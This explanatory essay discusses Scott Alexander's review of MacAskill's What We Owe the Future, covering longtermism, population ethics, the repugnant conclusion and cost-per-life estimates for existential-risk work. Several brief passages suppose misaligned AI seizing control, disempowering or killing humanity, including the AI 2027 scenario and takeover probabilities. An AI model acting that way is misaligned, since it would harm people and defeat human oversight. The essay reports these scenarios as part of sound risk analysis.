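# Scott Alexander's review of What We Owe the Future: the case for reducing existential risk without longtermism

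## MacAskill's book and the case for longtermism

In *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, the philosopher William MacAskill discusses how much people alive today should do for those who will live centuries or even millions of years after them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten on 23 August 2022. He agreed with most of MacAskill's practical priorities, including preventing a catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend). But he doubted that anyone needs a philosophy of the far future to reach those priorities, and he rejected part of MacAskill's philosophy outright.

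Both men write from within or close to effective altruism, a research field and social movement whose members look for the best ways to help others. MacAskill, who helped found the movement, was an associate professor at Oxford when the book came out. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, now describes him as a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. He came to his present views slowly. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that when the philosopher Toby Ord told him in 2009 about work on risks to humanity's survival, he thought it "crackpot". He turned to such work in earnest only around 2017.

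The exchange with Alexander began before the book appeared, when he posted *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 April 2022. He argued that the danger to people alive today persuades an audience more easily than the claims of distant generations. MacAskill replied in the comments after the first reviews of his book came out, and gave the definitions he prefers.

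### What longtermism claims

Longtermism, as he defines it in that reply, means treating the interests of people who will live later as one of the most important moral concerns of the present. On the strong version, those interests come ahead of every other concern. MacAskill defends only the weaker claim in the book, because he is more confident of it and thinks the difference has no practical effect yet. He told 80,000 Hours that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding the long-term future, and that he would be very happy with 1%. On this view, the question of whether to spend 10% or more can wait. Alexander still thought that the reasoning, followed to its end, pointed towards the stronger view.

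An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could qualify even if it killed nobody.

Some of the argument also depends on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, so an additional happy life is an improvement. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how an outcome affects people who exist anyway. This view is associated with neutrality, the claim that creating a person with a good life is, in itself, neither good nor bad. In his journal review of the book, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2023) recalls Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan for neutrality, that morality favours making people happy but is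 "indifferent about making happy people". MacAskill rejects neutrality and, Plant explains, ends up with something practically identical to the total view. The total view entails the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Alexander would not accept that conclusion.

### The argument from future people

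MacAskill builds his case on three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and people today can improve those future lives.

MacAskill illustrates the claim that future people count with a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If the hiker leaves the shards, a child will later cut herself. MacAskill asks whether it matters if the injury comes in a week or in a century, and answers that harm is harm whenever it happens. Alexander repeats a variation by a forum user called Levin, in which the hiker returns after ten years, sees a child cut herself on the same glass, and asks how old she is. She is eight, and the hiker walks off relieved because she did not exist when the bottle broke, an excuse nobody would accept. Alexander also wonders in passing whether the intuition weakens when a stranger dropped the bottle, which is closer to the situation of someone deciding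 whether to pay for protection against a future disaster.

The bottle example supports less than MacAskill later needs. In the natural reading, the child will exist whether or not the hiker picks up the glass. But present decisions affect whether most people of the far future will exist and who they will be. Plant calls them hypothetical people. A reader can believe that a person who is certain to live in 2100 counts as much as anyone, and still deny that anybody loses out by never existing. Accepting the example therefore doesn't commit a reader to the view that an empty future would be a loss to anybody.

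If humanity keeps its present size and lasts another 500 million years, a cautious estimate of how long the Earth will stay habitable, 50 quadrillion (50,000,000,000,000,000) people will live in the future. This figure assumes roughly ten billion lives a century for five million centuries. MacAskill prints several pages of small human figures, each representing ten billion people, and says that the complete diagram would fill 20,000 pages. Alexander points out that settling other galaxies would raise the total to perhaps 100 nonillion, a 1 followed by 32 zeros.

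With numbers this large, even a minute probability of helping could seem to outweigh everything else, and many people distrust such reasoning. Alexander thinks MacAskill can avoid this objection because his case involves something more like a 1% chance of affecting the far future than a one-in-a-hundred-million chance. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that people can actually make a difference. Plant shows why with a parody in which philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and their lives could go better, yet it hardly follows that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. A large population raises the value of an action only if the action affects a large part of it, so it isn't enough to reply that there are not 50 quadrillion philosophers. Whether an action can affect that many people is a factual question about history and technology.

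### Progress, survival and trajectory change

Alexander sorts the book's proposed ways of reaching the far future into progress, survival and trajectory change.

Faster economic growth would do little to change the very long run, because growth has to level off. At 2% a year, the world would be 10^86 times richer in ten thousand years, but there are fewer than 10^67 atoms within reach to make the goods from. Accelerating growth mostly means reaching the same plateau sooner. MacAskill worries instead about stagnation, since technological progress per person and population growth are both slowing. A civilisation stuck at today's level for millennia would spend them with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens but without good defences against either. Alexander's reservation is that anyone who wants to speed up technology needs to know that the defences will arrive before new weapons, which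 nobody ever knows.

The case for survival rests on a comparison that MacAskill takes from Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* set the terms for modern population ethics. Imagine a world of ten billion people and three outcomes:

- A: no war happens.
- B: a nuclear war kills nine billion people.
- C: a slightly larger war kills all ten billion.

A is plainly better than B, and B than C. Parfit asked which gap is wider. Counting deaths alone, the step from A to B adds nine billion and the step from B to C only one billion more. Parfit held that the step from B to C is much worse, because it also removes everyone who would have lived afterwards, which is 50 quadrillion people on MacAskill's figures. This answer depends on one's view of population ethics. If someone accepts neutrality and gives no separate weight to the continuation of humanity, those unlived lives are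 no loss and the gap between A and B is larger.

MacAskill nonetheless thinks that outcome C is hard to bring about. Greenland would remain habitable under the worst plausible warming, and New Zealand might escape both the bombs and the nuclear winter. He expects that survivors would rebuild even after a disaster that killed 99% of humanity. Hiroshima had power in some areas within a day of the atomic bomb, and survivors of a global collapse would inherit highly bred crops and the knowledge that farming is possible. He worries more about energy, because the first Industrial Revolution ran on easily mined coal, most of which is gone. He wants to leave the rest in the ground for this reason as well as for the climate.

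Trajectory change means improving the values or institutions of a civilisation that survives in any case. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that it makes the dispute over neutrality "essentially irrelevant" to longtermism, because if many people are going to live anyway, one can try to give them better lives. Plant objects that a policy with large effects also changes who meets whom and which children they have, so Bob is born instead of Angela. Bob's life may be happier than Angela's would have been, but the policy has not made life better for either of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it means that a strict person-affecting view threatens the case for improving the far future as well as the case for ensuring that people exist in it.

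MacAskill judges a possible change by multiplying its significance (how good the resulting state is, on average), its persistence (how long that state lasts) and its contingency (how much, and for how long, it depended on someone acting). His main historical example is the abolition of slavery. Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker, persuaded some fellow Quakers to oppose slavery, and they persuaded other Americans and Britons. MacAskill argues that economic forces did not make abolition inevitable, because it cost Britain so much. The price of sugar rose by about half. Compensation to slave owners was £20 million, or 40% of the Treasury's annual spending, and between 1807 and 1867 the campaign against other countries' slave trading cost almost 2% of national income a year.

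Alexander accepts that the abolitionists ended slavery sooner, but he is unsure that they locked anything in, or that without them race-based slavery would still have been widespread in 1950 or today. They may have been early leaders of a movement that would have found others, and MacAskill concedes that historians disagree. Plant thinks the delay would more likely have been a matter of decades, since other rights movements seem to have drawn on ideas that many people had at around the same time. Even a delay of 300 years, a generous estimate, would be short for a book that takes a million-year view. The British figures are good evidence against a purely economic explanation, but they bear on when slavery ended and are weak evidence on whether it would have lasted indefinitely.

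MacAskill thinks the present differs from the eighteenth century because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Software does not age, and its owners can copy it exactly. A government or company could therefore give its values to AI agents that enforced them for as long as civilisation lasted. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change a great deal. MacAskill also wants to limit competition between values so that people have time to reflect. Hanson fears that a central power strong enough to do this could itself cause the permanent lock-in MacAskill hopes to avoid.

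### Why AI takeover stands apart from extinction

AI is missing from the extinction scenarios above because MacAskill deals with it separately. If AI systems seized control, they could carry on a civilisation of their own, even without humans. The long-term question is then which civilisation continues, so AI takeover is closer to trajectory change than to Parfit's outcome C.

He set out the reasoning more fully three years later in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that anyone who regards an AI takeover as bad for the long term must judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and that preferring some civilisation to none is not enough. He applies the same reasoning to ordinary extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if Earth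 were left lifeless, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

The writer Erik Hoel, in *Book Review: What We Owe The Future*, called it sophomoric to treat the replacement of humanity by AI as bad only if the wrong values got locked in. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill put the probability of an AI takeover this century at around 3%, with an even chance that the AI systems would kill people rather than just disempower them. But his classification of takeover follows from a concern with the whole future, and it matters far less to someone whose first concern is the people a takeover might kill.

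### What readers should do, and Piper's criticism

MacAskill compares the future to an expedition into unknown country, where the travellers cannot plan a route but can pack sensibly. He recommends preparing for pandemics, reducing the risk of war, moving to clean energy and building sound international institutions. He thinks people know too little about AI safety and about longtermism itself, and should develop the research first. He bases this caution partly on the example of John Stuart Mill and other nineteenth-century utilitarians, who wanted Britain to save coal for posterity because they badly underestimated the reserves. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that their plan would probably have done harm. He suggests that individuals donate, engage in political activism, spread good ideas and have children, but he considers choosing a career by far the most important decision.

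Alexander found MacAskill's advice on values disappointing. He notes that slavery came to America gradually, and that a few different court rulings in the 1600s might have stopped or weakened it with a tiny fraction of the effort it later took. He wanted to know which present-day issues are at a similarly early stage, but MacAskill offers little beyond a general appeal for moral exploration. Alexander's own suggestion is to oppose octopus farming before an industry develops to defend it.

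Kelsey Piper, a journalist who shares most of MacAskill's worldview, thought the problem went deeper. In her review, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, she calls his views eccentric even among longtermists. Most of them put the risk of AI takeover well above 3%. They fear that developers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend, whereas MacAskill thinks developers are more likely to succeed and build in this century's narrow values. If he is right, improving human values now is urgent, but if the others are right, it will make little difference because AI systems will not adopt those values, and the task is to ensure that humanity has a future at all.

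Piper also objects to how MacAskill uses history. He shows that some people have changed the world for centuries, but does not ask what share of those who tried succeeded, or how many founded institutions that later drifted from their purpose. She points out that effective altruists have spent more than a decade trying to measure how deworming tablets affect children and are still quite uncertain. She doubts that abolition belongs in the argument, since the benefits to people already enslaved, and to their children and grandchildren, were reason enough for it.

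Piper's complaint about priorities has held up well. MacAskill has since moved further from the position she describes as typical, arguing in *Better Futures* (2025) that improving the quality of the future is about as important as making sure there is one. Piper would rather focus on preventing extinction in the next hundred years, because that work has goals people can name and check, such as better protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. She writes that many of the longtermists doing this work care deeply about the trillions of people who may come later, but expect the events they are trying to influence to happen quite soon.

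## Alexander's near-term case for reducing existential risk, and the replies of 2022

The near-term case for reducing existential risk counts only harm to people alive now or soon. Alexander made it in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the April 2022 forum post that his review quotes at length. The post makes two claims that need different evidence. The first, about persuasion, is that people will take existential risk more seriously if they hear about the danger to themselves and their families than if they hear first about the distant future. The second, about priorities, is that longtermism rarely recommends anything that a thoughtful person planning for the next hundred years would not also recommend. Several people who replied accepted the first claim but doubted the second.

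### The danger to people alive now

Alexander's main example was unaligned AI. He cited a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He told readers under about 50, in wording he called "deliberately inflammatory", that unaligned AI might kill them and everyone they know. Yet advocates of AI safety often began by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today.

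He said the same of pandemics and nuclear war, since the typical project that longtermist funds supported aimed to prevent a disaster within 10 to 30 years. Starting with the danger also focuses objections on the question that most needs answering, whether the risk is really high. He made an exception for philosophers, who he thought should say so if longtermism is their real motive. Neel Nanda had made the same case in an earlier post, which Alexander had read and half forgotten. Alexander's apology to Nanda is in the forum's archive of his comments, *All of Scott Alexander's Comments + Replies*.

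Cotra's estimates are now out of date. She had already moved her median to about 2040 by August 2022, when the review repeated the older figures, and 2031 is now little more than four years away. The near-term case also needs an estimate of how likely the technology is to kill people, which her dates don't provide. In September 2022, Future Matters, a monthly newsletter about longtermism, reported that Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 25% chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

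A commenter who taught introductory courses on effective altruism showed how much the near-term case depends on the probability of extinction. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next hundred years, that is equivalent to 7 million deaths a year, about 17 times the toll of malaria. At 1% the figure is 700,000, still comparable to malaria's toll, but at 0.1% it is 70,000, and other problems deserve the money more. Another commenter noted that for a longtermist, who counts all future generations, even a one-in-a-thousand chance over 30 years would leave AI among the most important problems.

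On Twitter that summer, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked whether the danger of AI killing everyone wasn't a strong enough case without the rest of longtermism. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied with what amounts to Parfit's comparison. Extinction would kill only four to eight times as many living people as a worst-case nuclear war, he said, but the gap is vastly larger once future generations count. He added that even a terrible engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, but he expected AI to leave none, which gives a longtermist a further reason to put AI first.

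### How often the two views disagree

Alexander granted that longtermists might fund work that others would not, such as research that raises economic growth by 0.01% a year for centuries, or slow work on a civilisation's values. But he rarely saw them do so unless the work also had effects sooner. Most of them expected AI to end or transform civilisation within a century, so they were planning for the same period as everyone else.

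He constructed an example to show what a real disagreement would require. A donor can lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain, or can have a 1% chance of averting a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. Poverty is 10% as bad as death. The sums are:

- Poverty: 1 billion × 10% = the equivalent of 100 million deaths.
- War: 10 billion × 1% = 100 million deaths.

Someone who counts only present people has no reason to prefer either option. A longtermist who uses MacAskill's figure of 50 quadrillion future people adds 500 trillion lives to the benefit of averting the war, and so chooses that. But Alexander admitted that he had made the poverty option certain only to make the two totals equal, and that donors almost never receive such an offer.

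His other calculation is closer to the choices donors face. With about 7 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction saves 7,000 lives on average. Charities like those recommended by GiveWell, a nonprofit that estimates how much good donations do, could save as many for about $30 million, or roughly $4,300 each. A donor who counts only present people should therefore choose those charities if $30 million buys less than a one-in-a-million reduction in risk. Alexander doubted that this conflict would arise, because nobody can reliably calculate such small effects and because $30 million spent on reducing risk could "probably do much better" than one in a million. The claim about priorities depends heavily on this last estimate, which is uncertain.

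### Lifland's test

On 14 August 2022, nine days before the review, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who wrote up Samotsvety's estimates the following month, tested the claim in a forum post. He pointed out that $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction is the same rate as $3 billion for a 0.01% reduction. Someone had recently proposed a fund that would pay up to $1 billion for a 0.01% reduction, so Alexander's break-even price was only three times that, well within the error of any such estimate. Donors also could not ignore effects just because they were small, since a single day's work by an average AI safety researcher presumably changes the risk by less than one in a million, and somebody still has to decide whether to pay for it.

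He then estimated how much it costs to save the life of one person alive today, or to do an equal amount of good, through different kinds of work. For work that reduces the risks, he divided the spending by the number of deaths it would prevent on average.

| Work | Calculation | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $100 million to $1 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.01%) | $125 to $1,250 |
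| AI risk | $3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) | $375 |
| Animal welfare | Global health figure ÷ 10 | $450 |
| Biorisk (pandemics, natural or engineered) | $104,167 from the same formula, lowered to an optimistic figure | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion ÷ (5 billion × 40% × 1%) | $1,250 |
| Global health | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 |

The AI figure starts from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending, or $3 billion. He took the level of risk from Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10%. The "1%" could mean a full percentage point or a hundredth of the existing risk. Lifland chose the second, more modest reading, on which the money lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9%. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points, multiplied by 8 billion people, is 8 million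 lives, so the $3 billion works out to $375 per life. The other reading would have given $37.50.

On these figures, AI safety work costs one-twelfth as much per life saved as global health work. The costs would be equal if $3 billion lowered the risk by about 0.008 of a percentage point instead of the 0.1 Lifland assumed. Lifland regarded figures within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other as roughly equal, because the inputs were so uncertain. He concluded that giving existential risk strong priority may require caring about future people. He had been suspicious from the start of the idea that people who disagree about whether future generations count at all should arrive at the same priorities.

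The figures for pandemics and nuclear war are weaker. Lifland's source for biorisk estimated that $250 billion would reduce the risk by 1%. Combined with Ord's 3% risk this century, that gives $104,167 per life. Lifland divided this by about a hundred, partly because the source called its estimate conservative and partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. For nuclear war, he said he assumed spending would be as effective as on biorisk, but he used $25 billion, a tenth of his source's figure. With $250 billion in both calculations, averting nuclear war costs $12,500 per life. Global health is then cheaper than either, and only the AI figure supports Alexander.

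### Objections to the estimates

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, argued that spending on existential risk has diminishing returns. He guessed that the first $1 billion would do a great deal of good. But he expected donors to spend at least tens of billions over the following decades, and he thought money added then would achieve 10 to 100 times less. If that applies to Lifland's AI figure, the cost per life rises to between $3,750 and $37,500, making the spending anywhere from slightly more cost-effective than global health to about eight times less. Todd thought it was probably wrong to claim that donors who ignore future people should give to existential risk, but that even moderate concern for future generations would be enough to put existential risk first.

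Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy also thought 80,000 Hours had been too optimistic, given the AI projects available to fund. He agreed with Alexander that the best pitch often leaves out the philosophy, but suspected that AI safety might compete with mosquito nets only if the value of future people is counted. The journalist Matthew Yglesias had argued in an essay that nobody needs big philosophical ideas to worry about extinction. He too expected the returns to a typical person's efforts on AI risk to fall very quickly. One commenter had worked on estimates that already assumed logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. In those estimates, AI safety was still cheaper per present life saved than GiveWell's charities, but only for roughly the first $3 billion.

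Another commenter objected that Lifland had counted all 8 billion people for a risk spread over a century. By 2090 most of them will have died of something else, and the rest will be old and have few years to lose. The objection matters less the sooner the danger comes, so early dates for AI help the near-term case both by making the threat more vivid and by threatening more of the people alive today. The objection weakens the animal welfare estimate more, because farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and a campaign for better cages mostly helps birds that have not yet hatched. If only beings alive today count, animal welfare work, which came closest to AI in the table, loses most of its value. But some commenters who were willing to count unhatched birds thought Lifland had given a chicken's suffering far too little weight. One put work against factory farming at 10 to 1,000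 times the value of work on existential risk.

The range for existential risk in general has a different flaw. Joshua TM, who co-led biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, pointed out that it came from a proposal about how much funders should be willing to pay. Proposing that GiveWell support anything that saves a life for $500 would not show that such opportunities exist. He also suspected that the proposed threshold already took future lives into account. Linch, the forum user who had proposed the threshold, said the comparison was not clearly mistaken but conceded that his numbers came largely from an afternoon's thought, while GiveWell's came from years of work. He added that some of the projects he had in mind would help survivors rebuild, which does little for most people alive at the time of a disaster.

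That concession points to a case where longtermism does change what people should do. If only present deaths count, raising a pandemic's death toll from 99% to 100% of humanity is only as bad as raising it from 80% to 81%. Refuges, bunkers and plans for rebuilding then look like poor value. They make sense mainly to someone who wants humanity to continue. Joshua TM noted that preventing a biological catastrophe sometimes requires different work from preventing extinction by biological means.

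### Alexander's answers

Alexander replied under Lifland's post that he wasn't sure who the numbers were meant to guide. An ordinary person choosing between preventing the death of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not consult a table. Effective altruists as a movement were already spending more on global health than on animals and AI combined, so they were not fully following even near-term estimates. An ideal philosopher would first have to settle other awkward questions, such as whether human extinction is partly good because it would end factory farming. To the extent that Alexander was a longtermist, it was because of his intuition that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

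Nuño Sempere, another commenter, answered that the numbers were for deciding how Sam Bankman-Fried should spend his money. Bankman-Fried was a cryptocurrency billionaire who was then funding much of the movement. Lifland said he wanted to know how to recruit people to work on existential risk. He thought it somewhat dishonest to tell recruits that the near-term argument was enough when it might not be. He thought it less dishonest if the recruiter also admitted that extinction seemed extra bad, which Alexander's original post had not mentioned.

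In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander noted that AI risk still came first in Lifland's table and that many people reject animal welfare, the only close competitor, because they don't care about animals. He thought donors could get nearly the right balance by considering where the next dollar does the most good and by dividing their giving among the moral views they find plausible, as a parliament divides seats among parties, and that common sense about extinction would correct any remaining imbalance.

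This is a reasonable defence of his practical advice, but it gives up part of the claim. The table puts AI ahead by a factor of 12, but its inputs could be wrong by more than that, so it cannot show that the near-term case is sufficient. And if extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, the case depends partly on something other than harm to people alive today. Alexander needs much less than MacAskill's 50 quadrillion lives, but his own population ethics may not allow him even that.

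Alexander and Lifland agreed about the danger itself. In April 2025 they and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress with two endings. In one of them, misaligned AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill's comment under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* responds to the April post, not the review. He doubted that anyone could tell by reasoning alone which message works best. The research organisation Rethink Priorities had tested several on the educated public, and he reported that longtermism and existential risk did about equally well. One of the three most popular messages called for preparing for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. Another warned that the odds of one's children or grandchildren facing such a threat were uncomfortably high, and the third was about a good future for their descendants.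 "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" were more popular terms than "existential risk".

AI came last when respondents were asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten risks, although MacAskill acknowledged that nobody had tested a message about AI. He had also seen many people on Twitter dismiss AI risk as a preoccupation of technology enthusiasts or a doomsday cult. Since most people working on existential risk think AI accounts for most of it, a pitch about existential risk soon becomes a pitch about AI. A commenter replied that two of the three winning messages were mostly about risk, which favours Alexander, and asked to see the data. This evidence does not settle the dispute over persuasion.

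MacAskill's deeper objection was that campaigners should promote their goals, not just the means that currently serve them. People who hear that eating less meat is good for their health may replace beef with chicken, which doesn't help animals and probably harms more of them. The campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s left environmentalists opposed to one of the best sources of clean energy. He said a sane world would do far more about catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he called any agreement between longtermists and others on what to do "a very fragile state of affairs", which new evidence or more money could easily end.

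He described three ways in which recruiting people through fear of extinction could go wrong:

- They might neglect the danger that developers solve the alignment problem and someone then uses AI to lock in bad values. MacAskill thought a large share of the future's expected value would be lost this way.
- They might decide that aligned AI would be so good for them personally that a small risk was worth taking, and try to speed it up. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.
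- AI progress might slow for a decade. The recruits would then drift away instead of moving to the next most important longtermist problem, and the people who had raised the alarm would lose credibility.

Progress has not slowed since, so the last worry remains untested. The risk of bad values matters most to the argument with Alexander, who complained in his review that he could not tell which practical questions separate longtermists from everyone else. Someone concerned only with survival has little reason to worry about a safe AI that preserves its makers' values for a million years, but MacAskill regards it as one of the main things that could go wrong. He still ended by suggesting that advocates try both messages and see which catches on, though he preferred longtermism because it was closer to what he believed.

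## The review's rejection of the repugnant conclusion, and its critics

Alexander's near-term case doesn't count future people. He explains in his Astral Codex Ten review that he was reluctant to include them because he thought that if he agreed that creating happy people is good, a philosopher could lead him by reasonable steps to the repugnant conclusion.

Alexander compared the reasoning in MacAskill's chapter on population ethics to a mugging. In his example, a philosopher jumps out of the bushes and demands his wallet, and he refuses. The philosopher asks whether drowning kittens is worse than petting them, and he cautiously agrees that it is. The philosopher then proves that anyone who holds both positions must allocate all the value in the world to geese. Alexander objects that the premises look harmless when he accepts them, and he learns only afterwards what they commit him to.

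### Why creating a happy child might be good

As Alexander retells it, MacAskill's argument starts with a child whose medical condition would be so painful that having the child would be wrong. MacAskill then imagines the condition becoming milder until having the child is exactly as good as having no child. Most people think it better to have a healthy child than this mildly ill one, which is why a pregnant woman with a vitamin deficiency would correct it. If having the healthy child is better than having the mildly ill one, and having the mildly ill one is exactly as good as having none, then having the healthy child is better than having none.

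The book also has a version aimed directly at neutrality. A woman who conceives now will have a child with migraines, but if she first takes supplements she will have a different child without them. Neutrality seems to imply that having either child is exactly as good as having none, and therefore that the two options are equally good, yet she plainly ought to wait. In *practical reasoning*, a Twitter thread, the philosopher Pete Wolfendale (2022) called this a "characteristically bad argument". He thinks that if she has a child, she should have the one without migraines, but that this doesn't settle whether she should have a child at all.

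*Neutrality about creating good lives* (Katie Steele, 2022) sets out another way to resist MacAskill's argument against neutrality. Defenders of neutrality can hold that having a child and having none are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Similarly, someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law, and a slightly higher salary in law need not settle it, even though the better-paid law job is clearly better than the worse-paid one. Having either of two possible children can likewise be incommensurate with having none, even though having one of them is better than having the other. MacAskill's argument needs exact equality, so it doesn't refute this form of neutrality.

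### From World A to the repugnant conclusion

The review measures happiness on a scale from 100, the happiest anyone can be, to −100, for people who strongly wish they had never been born. At 0, a person does not care whether they live or die. World A contains 5 billion people at 100. World B adds another 5 billion at 80, perhaps on a separate planet, without making the first group worse off. World C has 10 billion people, all at 95.

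| World | People and happiness | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion at 100 | 500 billion | 100 |
| B | 5 billion at 100, 5 billion at 80 | 900 billion | 90 |
| C | 10 billion at 95 | 950 billion | 95 |
| Next round | 20 billion at 90 | 1,800 billion | 90 |
| Next round | 40 billion at 85 | 3,400 billion | 85 |
| The review's endpoint | 1 trillion at 0.01 | 10 billion | 0.01 |

Moving from A to B adds good lives and harms nobody. Moving from B to C raises total and average welfare and makes everyone equal. Anyone who accepts both moves prefers C to A, and can repeat them until an enormous population has lives barely worth living.

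The review's final population of a trillion is too small. A trillion people at happiness 0.01 have a total of 10 billion, one-fiftieth of World A's original total, so on the total view that world is much worse. It would take more than 50 trillion people at 0.01 to exceed World A's total. If the early rounds continued in the same pattern, the population would pass a trillion while happiness was still at 60. The argument still works after this correction, because the population in a thought experiment can be made as large as necessary.

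Some readers thought the levelling step assumed communism without saying so. In a follow-up post replying to comments, Alexander defended the step, although rejecting it would have given him an easy way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. He asked readers to consider it in reverse: if they started with 10 billion people at 95, would they choose to raise half of them to 100 and lower the other half to 80? Nobody in the example has earned more than anyone else, and the question is only which world to create.

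MacAskill suggests that a life at 0.01 might be tolerable, because people avoid suicide out of stubbornness or moral objections even when their lives are worse than that. Parfit described such a life as one of Muzak and potatoes. In the follow-up, Alexander considered surveys MacAskill cites, in which 16% of Americans said their lives contained more suffering than happiness and 9% wished they had never been born. He guessed that the neutral point lies around the tenth percentile of people today, which in the United States might mean someone living on about $15,000 a year. This estimate is very rough, since it combines different surveys and treats income as a proxy for happiness. Even if such lives are not awful, Alexander found it repugnant to hold down people's standard of living forever to make room for more people, and wrote that he did not care how large the population was.

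### Alexander's two positions

In the review, Alexander's first response was "Just don't create new people!" He admitted that it was slightly awkward to deny that creating happy people is praiseworthy, but accepting the repugnant conclusion seemed much worse. If he had to state a theory, he would say that creating people whose lives are below zero is always bad, and that creating people whose lives are positive but below average is "neutral to slightly bad". This seems to imply that very poor people should not have children. He called their having children a very minor sin, more than outweighed by the parents' joy.

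Alexander did not treat even these commitments as binding. He wrote that if MacAskill proved they required him to let seagulls peck out his eyes, he would choose other axioms. If every set of axioms had terrible implications when extended to infinity, he would refuse to extend any of them that far, since he could always stay in World A.

The first theory would rule out a large share of births at any time, because many children will be less happy than average, and if people obeyed it the average would rise and rule out others who had previously passed. It also makes the ethics of having a child depend on the happiness of strangers. Parfit objected to average views on the ground that research on ancient Egypt cannot be relevant to whether a couple should have children. A harder problem is the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people with lives worse than nothing than people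 with good lives. Suppose each happy but below-average life counts as −0.001 and a life of torture as −100. Then adding one tortured person is better than adding 100,001 happy ones. Alexander could avoid this by calling the addition of happy but below-average people "neutral" instead of "slightly bad", but he would then lose his reason for refusing to move from World A to World B.

Maximising average wellbeing does no better, as the review shows. If 5 billion people are in hell at −100, adding 5 billion more at −90 raises the average to −95, which is obviously no improvement. MacAskill also rejects a high threshold that a life must exceed before it counts as a gain, because this too leads to the sadistic conclusion. Plant reports that MacAskill's own view does include a low positive threshold, as a compromise between theories he is uncertain about.

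A reader pointed Alexander to a theorem that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius published in 2000. In plain terms, Arrhenius proved that any theory that ranks whole populations by their members' wellbeing, and meets some very modest conditions, must accept at least one of these:

- the repugnant conclusion;
- the sadistic conclusion;
- a preference for some unequal population over an equal one of the same size with higher average wellbeing;
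- giving no weight to any improvement except one to the worst life.

Alexander replied that he had forgotten about this result, and revised his position. He now held that it is wrong to create people with welfare below zero, but that morality implies "nothing at all" about creating people above it. People could decide whether to create them based on how they felt that day and how likely the decision was to lead to something terrible. This position avoids the theorem because it doesn't try to rank every population. It also drops the penalty for below-average lives, so it no longer implies the sadistic conclusion. But it is a form of neutrality, which has its own problems.

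### A first step that benefits everyone

A forum post, *The standard person-affecting view doesn't solve the Repugnant Conclusion*, answers the review by changing the first step so that it also helps the people who already exist. Suppose 5 billion people start at a happiness of 90. The first step raises them to 91 and adds 5 billion others at 70. Someone neutral about the newcomers should welcome this, because everyone who already existed is better off. The second step levels all 10 billion at 85, which raises the total and the average but leaves the original population five points below where they started. A small penalty for each new life only requires a larger first gain. With a penalty of 0.1, the sequence stops at a happiness of about 0.101 instead of 0.001.

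In the review, Alexander said he would ask where a series of switches ended before making the first one. A commenter under the forum post defended this by arguing that people who bring newcomers into existence also take on obligations to them, and should count the burden of those obligations in the first step. If the levelling is sure to follow, the original population is choosing a fall from 90 to 85, and neutrality gives them no reason to accept it.

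Philosophers have developed this idea into theories on which the value of an outcome depends on what else was possible. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends "restricted neutrality", the view that adding happy people is neutral only if no other available outcome would be better for them. If A and B are the only options, the people at 80 have no complaint, because B is the best they could have had. If C is also available, they lose 15 points they could have had, and this counts against B. C in turn is worse for the original population, who could have stayed at 100. That leaves A, because on her view a person who never exists in A suffers no loss that counts against A.

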